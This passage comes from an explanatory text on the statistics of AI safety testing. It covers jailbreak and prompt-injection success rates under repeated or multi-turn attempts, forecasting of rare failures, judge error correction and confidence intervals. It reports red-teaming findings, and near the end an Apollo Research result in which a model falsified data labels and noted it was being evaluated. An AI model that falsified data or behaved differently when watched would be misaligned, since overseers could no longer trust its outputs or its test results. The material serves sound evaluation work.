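In the second case, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with a baseline of unmodified prompts, but gave each method about 50 tries per prompt and the baseline only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 tries as well, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83 on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the methods seem to have done no better than repeating the unmodified prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a new jailbreak's best result in many tries should show that it beats simple repetition.

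Repetition isn't always so effective. In Luo and Han's baseline, plain requests succeeded against a Llama 2 model on only 9% of goals in 80 attempts. They used a temperature of 1 instead of 2, a different judge and different requests. The earlier audit of Chu and colleagues' prompts showed that many asked for nothing a provider would forbid, which would have raised the 0.83. Attackers may also be unable to set the temperature in a finished product. Chu and colleagues' comparison was unfair either way, but 0.83 should not be taken as typical of what repetition can do.

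### Current rates that state the effort

Some developers and testing firms now publish the attempt budget along with the rate. For its multi-turn jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports "worst-case defender success". With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of them, so the measure equals one minus the attack success rate within n attempts. The attackers are automated and can change their approach in response to the model's answers. OpenAI plots the result against the size of the budget and reports that Astra improved on earlier models. A curve is more useful than a single rate because readers can look up the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about. How quickly the curve falls also indicates how the failures are spread.

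The Astra system card reports two tests of indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal test, attacks succeeded on 0.21% of queries on average. In an external test by Gray Swan, based on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%. The larger number of attempts can explain only part of this difference. If a single attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time on average, 15 attempts can break at most 3.1% of the scenarios, however the successes are spread across them. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder for the model than OpenAI's own. The external test showed a smaller improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's 27.0% in Gray Swan's test, but about one eighteenth of Sol's rate in the internal test.

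Gray Swan launched a public record of such results in December 2026. According to iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 prompt injection attacks 2.3% of the time and its Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the 15 attacks were different, so the figures do not show what would happen if someone repeated one attack 15 times.

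The number of attempts allowed varies between tests in the same record. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, these rates are 1.4% and 2.9%. They are not comparable with the similar rates for the two Gemini models, because the prompt injection test gave an attacker fifteen attempts. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Someone seeking a weapon has every reason to keep trying, so the single-attempt rate probably understates the risk.

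Gray Swan's public competitions show that attackers differ as much as prompts do. Its tracker lists 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages (157,308) succeeded, but only 1,179 participants had any success, averaging about 133 successes each. Many of the others presumably gave up after a few messages, so skill doesn't explain all of the difference. Even so, the 2.8% rate per message is too high for most participants and too low for the best, who should matter most to a developer planning for a determined attacker.

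Cisco found that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. At the single-prompt rate, five independent prompts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. If a conversation gives an attacker about five chances, much of the increase could come from the number of chances rather than from the gradual persuasion usually associated with long conversations. The published rates do not separate the two effects, but a test could do so by giving the single-prompt attacker as many fresh attempts as the conversation has turns.

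Among the 15 models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off may have had the highest conversation rate, at 88.30%. Cisco concludes that none of the closed models it tested can be called safe under iterative attack. This conclusion groups together very different models, since Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a rate of only about 8%. Cisco had earlier found a similar pattern in open models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them with automated attacks and found conversation rates two to ten times the single-prompt rates. The highest was 92.78%, for Mistral Large-2.

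### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Even a test of hard prompts will miss the rarest failures, which may still occur in a product that handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures before they happen. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's models.

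The method starts from the fact that a prompt that has never succeeded can still have a small chance of success. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses to the same prompt. For a specific piece of harmful text, they can also calculate it directly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each word, given the prompt and the words before it. Two prompts that both produced refusals in an ordinary test may have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

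If a product receives n prompts with chances p₁ to pₙ and answers each of them once, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated tries, but with a different chance for each prompt. The researchers call the result the aggregate risk. They also forecast the highest chance among the n prompts (the worst-query risk) and the share of prompts whose chance is above some threshold (the behaviour frequency). All three depend mainly on the few most dangerous prompts, which a small test is unlikely to contain.

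Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts that the test does contain. They convert each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

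The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line to larger values of n.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. As n grows tenfold, −log p (using natural logarithms) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. Among 10,000 prompts it would reach about 5.2, so the worst prompt would have about a 0.6% chance of succeeding. Among 100,000 it would reach 3.9, for a chance of about 2%. The developer would learn that a prompt that succeeds one time in fifty will probably appear as the number of prompts grows, although no prompt in the test came near that rate.

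To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, this rose to 86% for the misuse tests. The average error was about 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

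The direction of the errors also matters, since a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method is cautious, overestimating the risk more often than not. Its overestimates also grew as the researchers forecast further ahead.

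Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was much lower, at 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed on more than half its tries. This took up to several million responses, which would be hard to justify for every policy area. Testers can reduce that number by taking further samples only from the prompts that already look most dangerous, since the method needs only the top ten.

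The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so that real use differs only in having more of them. Adversarial testers will find this hard to meet. Jones and colleagues accept that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and that people may start using it in new ways. A forecast made from last month's jailbreaks therefore cannot account for a new kind of jailbreak. The line may also bend beyond the range that the researchers checked. They checked it up to at most a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to billions of requests is an increase of about a million times.

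Developers could reduce the first problem by using prompts from a limited trial release, as the researchers suggest, or by applying the method to live traffic. With live traffic, they would track the highest elicitation probability among recent prompts and update the forecast as new prompts arrived. A rise would give them warning before the first failure, unless the new attacks succeeded immediately.

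## Who decides that a response failed, and how to correct for their errors

In the invented example, a judge marked 80 responses as failures. If the judge was wrong about some of them or missed others, 8% is not the share of responses that actually broke the policy. Choosing prompts carefully and stating the number of attempts cannot correct the judge's errors.

A judge can flag an acceptable response or miss a real failure, and a filter can make the same two kinds of mistake. The judge's true positive rate (TPR), which research papers often call "recall" or "sensitivity", is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real failures. To measure any of these rates, a developer needs a standard to compare the judge with, which in practice means labels from people.

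### People, classifiers and prompted models

Human raters can consider context and explain their decisions, but they are slow, so software marks most of the responses in a large test.

A trained safety classifier takes little compute to run, but its definition of harm comes from its training examples and may differ from the developer's policy. The developer can instead prompt a general language model with the request, the response and a description of what counts as a failure, and have it output yes or no. The developer can adapt this judge to a new policy by rewriting the instructions, but the verdicts can vary a lot between models.

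*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared one trained classifier and three prompted models with human labels on 596 responses. The last column below follows from Gao's other results, which imply that people labeled about 45% of the responses harmful.

| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Violation rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (trained) | 84% | 97% | 53% |
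| Phi-3.5-mini (prompted) | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (prompted) | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses would get a violation rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. The judge with the highest precision missed 83% of the failures, so high precision alone does not make a good judge. These results come from a small, single-author preprint, and the comparison favours the classifier because HarmBench built the set of responses to validate it. The prompted models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and a current frontier model would probably miss far fewer failures.

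*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) found a similar spread with newer prompted judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For one attack method, the measured success rate was 6%, 10% or 88%, depending on the judge. Each judge also guided the attack while it ran, so the three rates come from different sets of responses, and some of the spread may reflect real differences between those sets.

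Some of the mistakes they describe are easy for a person to spot. A model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent wrote a warning to parents instead, and a search for refusal phrases counted this as a successful attack. In another case, a model asked about secretly using other people's devices to mine cryptocurrency gave advice on investigating a compromised wallet. A prompted judge counted that as a success too, presumably because the subject was similar.

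Davis and colleagues propose breaking the judge's task into easier ones. A model sees only the response and writes down the request that it would answer, ignoring anything the response merely repeats or refuses. The judge then decides whether this reconstruction matches the original request or a decoy, and repeats the comparison for each of five decoys. The response counts as a failure only if the judge picks the original request in most of the comparisons. For the attack above, the gap between the lowest and highest success rates fell from 82 percentage points to 12, and the method almost never mistook a refusal for a failure. However, it missed many real failures, because a harmful answer may reveal too little for the model to work out the request. Those misses may be acceptable when comparing attacks, but before a launch they could make a model look safer than it is. The researchers advise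 against using the method alone to certify a model as safe.

### Why people disagree

Human labels are the standard in all these comparisons, but people often disagree. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a project led by Google researchers, measured this disagreement using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States from different age and ethnic groups, and every rater assessed the chatbot's last response in every conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe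 and 6% unsure.

A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of the conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the majority safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A violation rate based on the expert labels would therefore be 26 percentage points higher than one based on the majority vote.

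Loosely defined harms probably explain part of the gap. About 22% of the conversations concerned race and 14% politics. A rater had to decide, for instance, whether a remark incited hatred or played down a controversial topic, and reasonable people disagree about such judgments. The experts also wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed violations that an ordinary reader would overlook.

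Some disagreement between raters is error, as when a tired rater misreads a response. But two careful raters may sincerely disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Clearer instructions can reduce errors, but they can also make raters who sincerely disagree give the same answer, even though some users will still find the joke hateful. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate error from sincere disagreement.

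With few raters, the label can depend on who is asked. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. If 40% of all possible raters would call a response unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe about 35% of the time. The rest of the time, it would not be counted as a failure.

A developer therefore has to decide whose judgment to use as the standard. If the test asks whether responses break a written policy, the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues supports using an expert who knows the policy. To find out how many users would object to a response, the developer would do better to ask a varied group and report the share who object, since a majority vote hides a large minority.

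### Which cases go to people

A developer that sends ambiguous cases to experts, as Google does, needs a way to find those cases. Many automated judges give a probability of failure as well as a verdict. The developer might accept the verdict when that probability is below 20% or above 80% and have a person decide the rest. It could also run two different judges and have a person decide when the judges disagree. If two human raters disagree, an expert can settle the case and add the reason to the guidelines, so that later raters treat similar responses the same way.

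This procedure finds mistakes only where a judge is unsure or another judge disagrees. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated judges and found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases where the automated judge was confident.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

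If a developer knows a judge's TPR and FPR, it can correct the violation rate without checking every response. The true rate is the share of all responses that are real failures. The judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The rest of the responses, a share of 1 − true rate, are acceptable, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. The observed rate is the sum of the two groups:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

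Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR then gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same result and identifies it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

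Suppose the judge in the invented example has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03. The true rate is then (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 5.7%. About 57 of the 1,000 responses were real failures. The judge flagged about 52 of them and missed five or six. It also flagged about 28 of the 943 acceptable responses, for a total of 80 flagged responses.

The judge's precision is 52 out of 80, or 0.65. Some researchers, including Schwinn and Gao, correct a reported rate by multiplying it by precision, which here gives 5.2%. This removes the 28 false alarms but does not add back the five or six failures the judge missed. The corrected rate is still close to the true rate because this judge misses only one failure in ten. For the weakest prompted model in Gao's comparison, the same correction would lower the reported rate from 3.0% to 2.7%, although people had found 45% of the responses harmful. Gao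 acknowledges that multiplying by precision does not fix a low TPR.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the FPR because most responses are acceptable, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds many false alarms. With an FPR of 0.05 instead of 0.03, the corrected rate would be 3.5%. With an FPR of 0.08, it would be zero, since false alarms alone would account for all 80 flags. A similar error in the TPR matters much less: lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the corrected rate only from 5.7% to 6.5%.

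Applying the original correction to each policy area gives these rates:

| Policy area | Observed violation rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Harassment and hate | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| Fraud | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| All areas | 8.0% | 5.7% |

The table implies that all six self-harm failures were false alarms, but someone should read the six responses before accepting that. The calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates in every area, and dangerous advice to a person in distress may be much easier to recognise than a hateful joke. If the judge's FPR for self-harm is really 0.005, the true self-harm failure rate is 2.8%.

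The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a TPR above the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags failures and acceptable responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. If they are close, the formula magnifies errors because it divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by about 1.1 points when the difference is 0.87, and by five points when it is 0.2.

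A failure rate close to zero may mean only that the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that without independent human labels, a 0% rate from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate.

### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

Using the same judge for two systems does not make their attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of the attacks. The judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, but the attack success rates calculated from its labels are 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other.

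This can happen because accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake. The figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system's responses:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

For the second system they imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

The judge misjudges 20% of the responses in both cases. Most of these errors are false alarms for the first system and missed failures for the second. A reader who saw only the two success rates would think the second system is safer.

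Real judges make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. A judge may also favour responses from its own model, or make more errors on responses of a certain length. Errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, and judges can mistake the confused answers that result for harmful ones, which makes the attack look more successful than it was.

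A developer that compares two versions of one model has the same problem. If engineers fine-tune the model to explain its refusals at greater length, the judge may make more or fewer mistakes on the new responses, which would change the reported rate even if the true rate stayed the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the judge's error rates on one model's responses to correct another model's reported rate, unless the evaluator can justify it. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

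### Judges under attack conditions

Schwinn and colleagues examined how well judges assess the responses that attacks produce. They sent 100 harmful requests from a public test set to four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and with several attack methods. They then compared human labels for 6,642 responses with the verdicts of four published safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier that Gao tested. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest.

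The judges' average accuracy was only between 50% and 60% on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 and 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold at which a judge flags a response did not solve the problem, because harmful and harmless responses received similar scores.

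These results apply to an unusually difficult set of responses. The researchers first screened every response with a fifth judge and had people label only those it flagged. Some attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, and most of the responses were refusals or irrelevant, so labelling them all would have used up the budget. But nobody measured how many failures the screening judge missed. The screening also removed most of the easy refusals, on which the four judges would presumably have done well. The HarmBench classifier classified 90% of the responses correctly in Gao's comparison, so "near chance" describes its performance on these hard cases, not in general.

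The paper also contradicts itself about how many of the labelled responses were harmful. It lists 1,437 responses (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, and a revised version from March 2026 still contains the error. The counts are almost certainly right. People scored harm from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as harmless, and the researchers say that the number of responses fell as the score rose. The two lowest scores must therefore make up at least 40% of the responses, so the harmless share cannot be 22%. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the responses that the screening judge had flagged were harmful.

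Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. Suppose a model never fails on a prompt, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses, independently each time. The judge will flag at least one of ten responses 26% of the time, and at least one of 50 responses 78% of the time. If one flagged response counts as a success, an attack can have a high success rate without producing a harmful response. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they multiplied the rates by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

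### Measuring a judge's errors

To estimate error rates for its own test, a developer first fixes the policy and the judge's instructions and threshold. For each model version and type of attack, it then draws one random sample of flagged responses and another of unflagged ones. People label both samples under the same policy, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The unflagged sample is needed to find failures the judge missed.

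In the invented example, suppose that people label all 80 flagged responses and a random 460 of the 920 unflagged ones. They confirm 52 of the flagged responses as failures and find three more among the unflagged. Since they checked only half of the unflagged responses, they estimate that the judge missed six in all. The total is 58 failures, or 5.8%, which agrees with the formula apart from rounding. The same estimate can be written as:

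true rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of failures among the unflagged

The first term is the precision correction, 5.2%, and the second adds back the missed failures, 0.6%.

A team that reuses the judge's TPR and FPR on later responses from the same version and attack type must also allow for the unequal sampling. The estimated TPR is 52 out of 58, or 0.90, and the FPR is 28 out of 942, or 0.03. If the team forgot that it had checked only half of the unflagged responses, it would get a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.06. Together, these small errors would lower the corrected violation rate to 2.5%, less than half the right answer.

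The sample contained only three missed failures. Another random sample could easily have contained one or six, making the corrected rate 5.4% or 6.4%. The confidence interval around a corrected rate must therefore be wider than one that treats the judge as perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test responses and the human-labelled sample.

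The developer can publish the uncorrected rate beside the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, counts both violations that software can verify and others that a judge flags. It reports the verified violations as a lower bound, includes the uncorrected total in its main result, and gives the corrected rate separately to show how much the judge's errors might matter. Publishing both rates is sensible when the judge's error rates are estimated from a small sample, because the corrected rate may then be less certain than the uncorrected one.

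Labelling takes a manageable amount of time. Raters in Google's DICES study typically spent about two minutes on a conversation. At that speed, one person would need 18 hours for the 540 labels in the example. Comparing two model versions under three types of attack would require six such samples, or 108 hours of labelling, and twice that if two people labelled every response.

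## Sampling error, small categories and comparisons between versions

If the developer in the invented example wrote another 1,000 prompts in the same way, the model would probably not fail on exactly 80 of them. It might fail on 71 or 92, even with the same model, policy and judge. This variation is called sampling error, and many researchers don't report it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

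### A confidence interval for a failure rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the developer repeated the test many times with fresh prompts from the same source, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

The usual method starts from the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score. For an observed violation rate p on n prompts:

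standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For 80 failures in 1,000, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points and the interval runs from 6.3% to 9.7%.

This method works badly when failures are few, because an observed rate near zero produces a standard error near zero. One failure in 200 would give an interval from −0.5% to 1.5%. With no failures, the interval would shrink to a single point at 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never fails.

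The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate π that satisfies:

|p − π| ≤ z√(π(1 − π) / n)

Here z is 1.96. Squaring both sides and solving for π gives the two ends of the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 80 failures in 1,000 this is (0.08 + 0.0019 ± 0.0169) / 1.0038, or 6.5% to 9.8%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for failure rates in tests of 15 to 100 items, after comparing methods in simulations. It also suits larger tests with few failures, such as the separate policy areas here:

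| Policy area | Failures | Violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 12 of 300 | 4.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| Harassment and hate | 50 of 300 | 16.7% | 12.9% to 21.3% |
| Fraud | 12 of 200 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| All areas | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 6.5% to 9.8% |

The model clearly fails more often on harassment and hate than in the other three areas, but the test results are not precise enough to rank those three. The fraud rate is twice the self-harm rate, yet the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points.

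### Which prompts the interval describes

Miller treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited "super-population" of similar questions, and the interval describes the model's rate over that population. In the invented example, the population is every prompt the same writers could have produced with the same instructions and software. This population differs from the requests that users send.

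*New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a developer only wants to know how a model does on its own set of 1,000 prompts, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses. The ordinary interval also includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it is too wide for this purpose, though it is valid for claims about the wider population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

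Collecting more responses to each prompt reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the responses. In the earlier case, one prompt in five fails 40% of the time and the rest never fail, for an overall rate of 8%. The variance of a single mark, p(1 − p), is 0.0736, of which 0.0256 comes from differences between prompts and 0.048 from chance in the responses. Collecting ten responses to each of the 1,000 prompts cuts the response part to 0.0048, and the margin of error falls from 1.7 percentage points to 1.1. Further responses to the same prompts could not bring it below about 1.0. A team that treated the 10,000 responses as independent would wrongly report a margin of 0.5.

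Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. A model that fails on a prompt 40% of the time at the normal setting might never fail on it at a temperature of zero.

Official guidance on these questions mostly concerns ordinary benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing. Adversarial testers can borrow the benchmark formulas, but these assume random sampling, which fits adversarial testing less well because testers choose prompts they expect to work.

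The interval accounts only for chance in sampling. Earlier calculations for the invented model gave rates outside its range of 6.5% to 9.8%. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the rate to 5.7%, and doubling the number of harassment prompts raised it to 10%. An attacker with ten tries per prompt could succeed on as many as 57% of the prompts. A larger test would not resolve these differences. With 800 failures in 10,000 prompts and the same judge, the interval would narrow to between 7.5% and 8.5%, leaving the corrected rate even further outside it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, advises testers to report intervals that account for both sampling and judge error.

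### Near-duplicate prompts

The formulas above assume that each prompt is an independent draw. Expanding a small seed set with software breaks this assumption, because a model that fails on one version of a request is more likely to fail on a rewording of it.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of prompts in the same group (or cluster), and the term is larger when their results tend to match. The calculation is simple if every seed has m variants and the results within a seed have a correlation of ρ. Each prompt then has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ times the variance of a single prompt:

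variance of the rate = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Suppose the developer made its 1,000 prompts from 100 seeds, with ten variants of each, and the correlation within a seed is 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from about 1.7 percentage points to 3.2, and the Wilson interval becomes 5.3% to 11.9%.

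Adding more variants of each seed would hardly help, because with 100 seeds and this correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 333 independent prompts (100 divided by 0.3). If the developer instead wrote 500 seeds and made two variants of each, the same total of 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 770 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, judging by Miller's results for Anthropic models. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, the standard error was 0.86 points without clustering and 1.62 with it, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 by the formula above. Clustering roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, but increased it by only 10% on another. None of these tests concerned harmful content, and results for rewordings of an attack could be more or less strongly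 correlated than results for translations of a mathematics question. A developer can calculate the clustered error from its own results if it records which seed each prompt came from. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

### When no prompt fails

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies:

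(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1% after 300 tries without a failure. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The Wilson interval splits it between both sides and has a slightly higher upper end, 1.3%. To support a claim of a rate below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 independent tries with no failures.

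Near-duplicate prompts also weaken a result with no failures. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If those prompts provide only as much information as 270 independent ones, the limit is 1.1%. The team cannot estimate the correlation when every result is the same, so a cautious analyst would count only the 100 seeds, which gives a limit of 3%.

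The Astra system card contains several zeros of this kind. OpenAI reports that in simulated workplaces, Astra caused service disruption in 0.0% of tests without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 0.3% with one. The policy seems unlikely to have caused the disruption, so the true rate without it was probably above zero. The table gives no confidence intervals, and readers can't apply the rule of three because it also omits the number of tests.

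Another result in the card shows that a very low upper limit for one version of a task gives no assurance about another version. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit at 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times that limit. Apollo considered the low rates weak evidence, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

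### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose a new version of the invented model fails on 60 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 80 for the old version. If each version had received its own random set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 1.1 percentage points. The interval around the 2.0-point difference would run from −0.2 to 4.2 points, so chance could explain the improvement.

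But both versions received the same prompts, and some prompts are harder than others for both. Miller recommends subtracting the two marks for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. Prompts on which the versions agree have a difference of zero. Suppose the results were:

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 45 | 35 |
| Old version passes | 15 | 905 |

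The difference is still 2.0 points, or (35 − 15) / 1,000, but its standard error is only 0.7 points. The interval now runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the improvement is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion, using only the 50 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would then occur about 0.7% of the time, which is the p-value. For small tests, Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives about 0.5% here.

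OpenAI gives 95% intervals in the Astra card's table of results on fixed jailbreak prompts. On cybersecurity prompts, Astra resisted 91.5% of attacks (88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, resisted 87.5% (83.8% to 90.5%). The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the models are equally robust. The difference is 4.0 points, with an interval of about −0.5 to 8.5 if the results are treated as independent. If the models' results on the same prompts had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 0.2 to 7.8, and the difference would be statistically significant. The table doesn't give the correlation, so readers can't tell whether the difference is significant.

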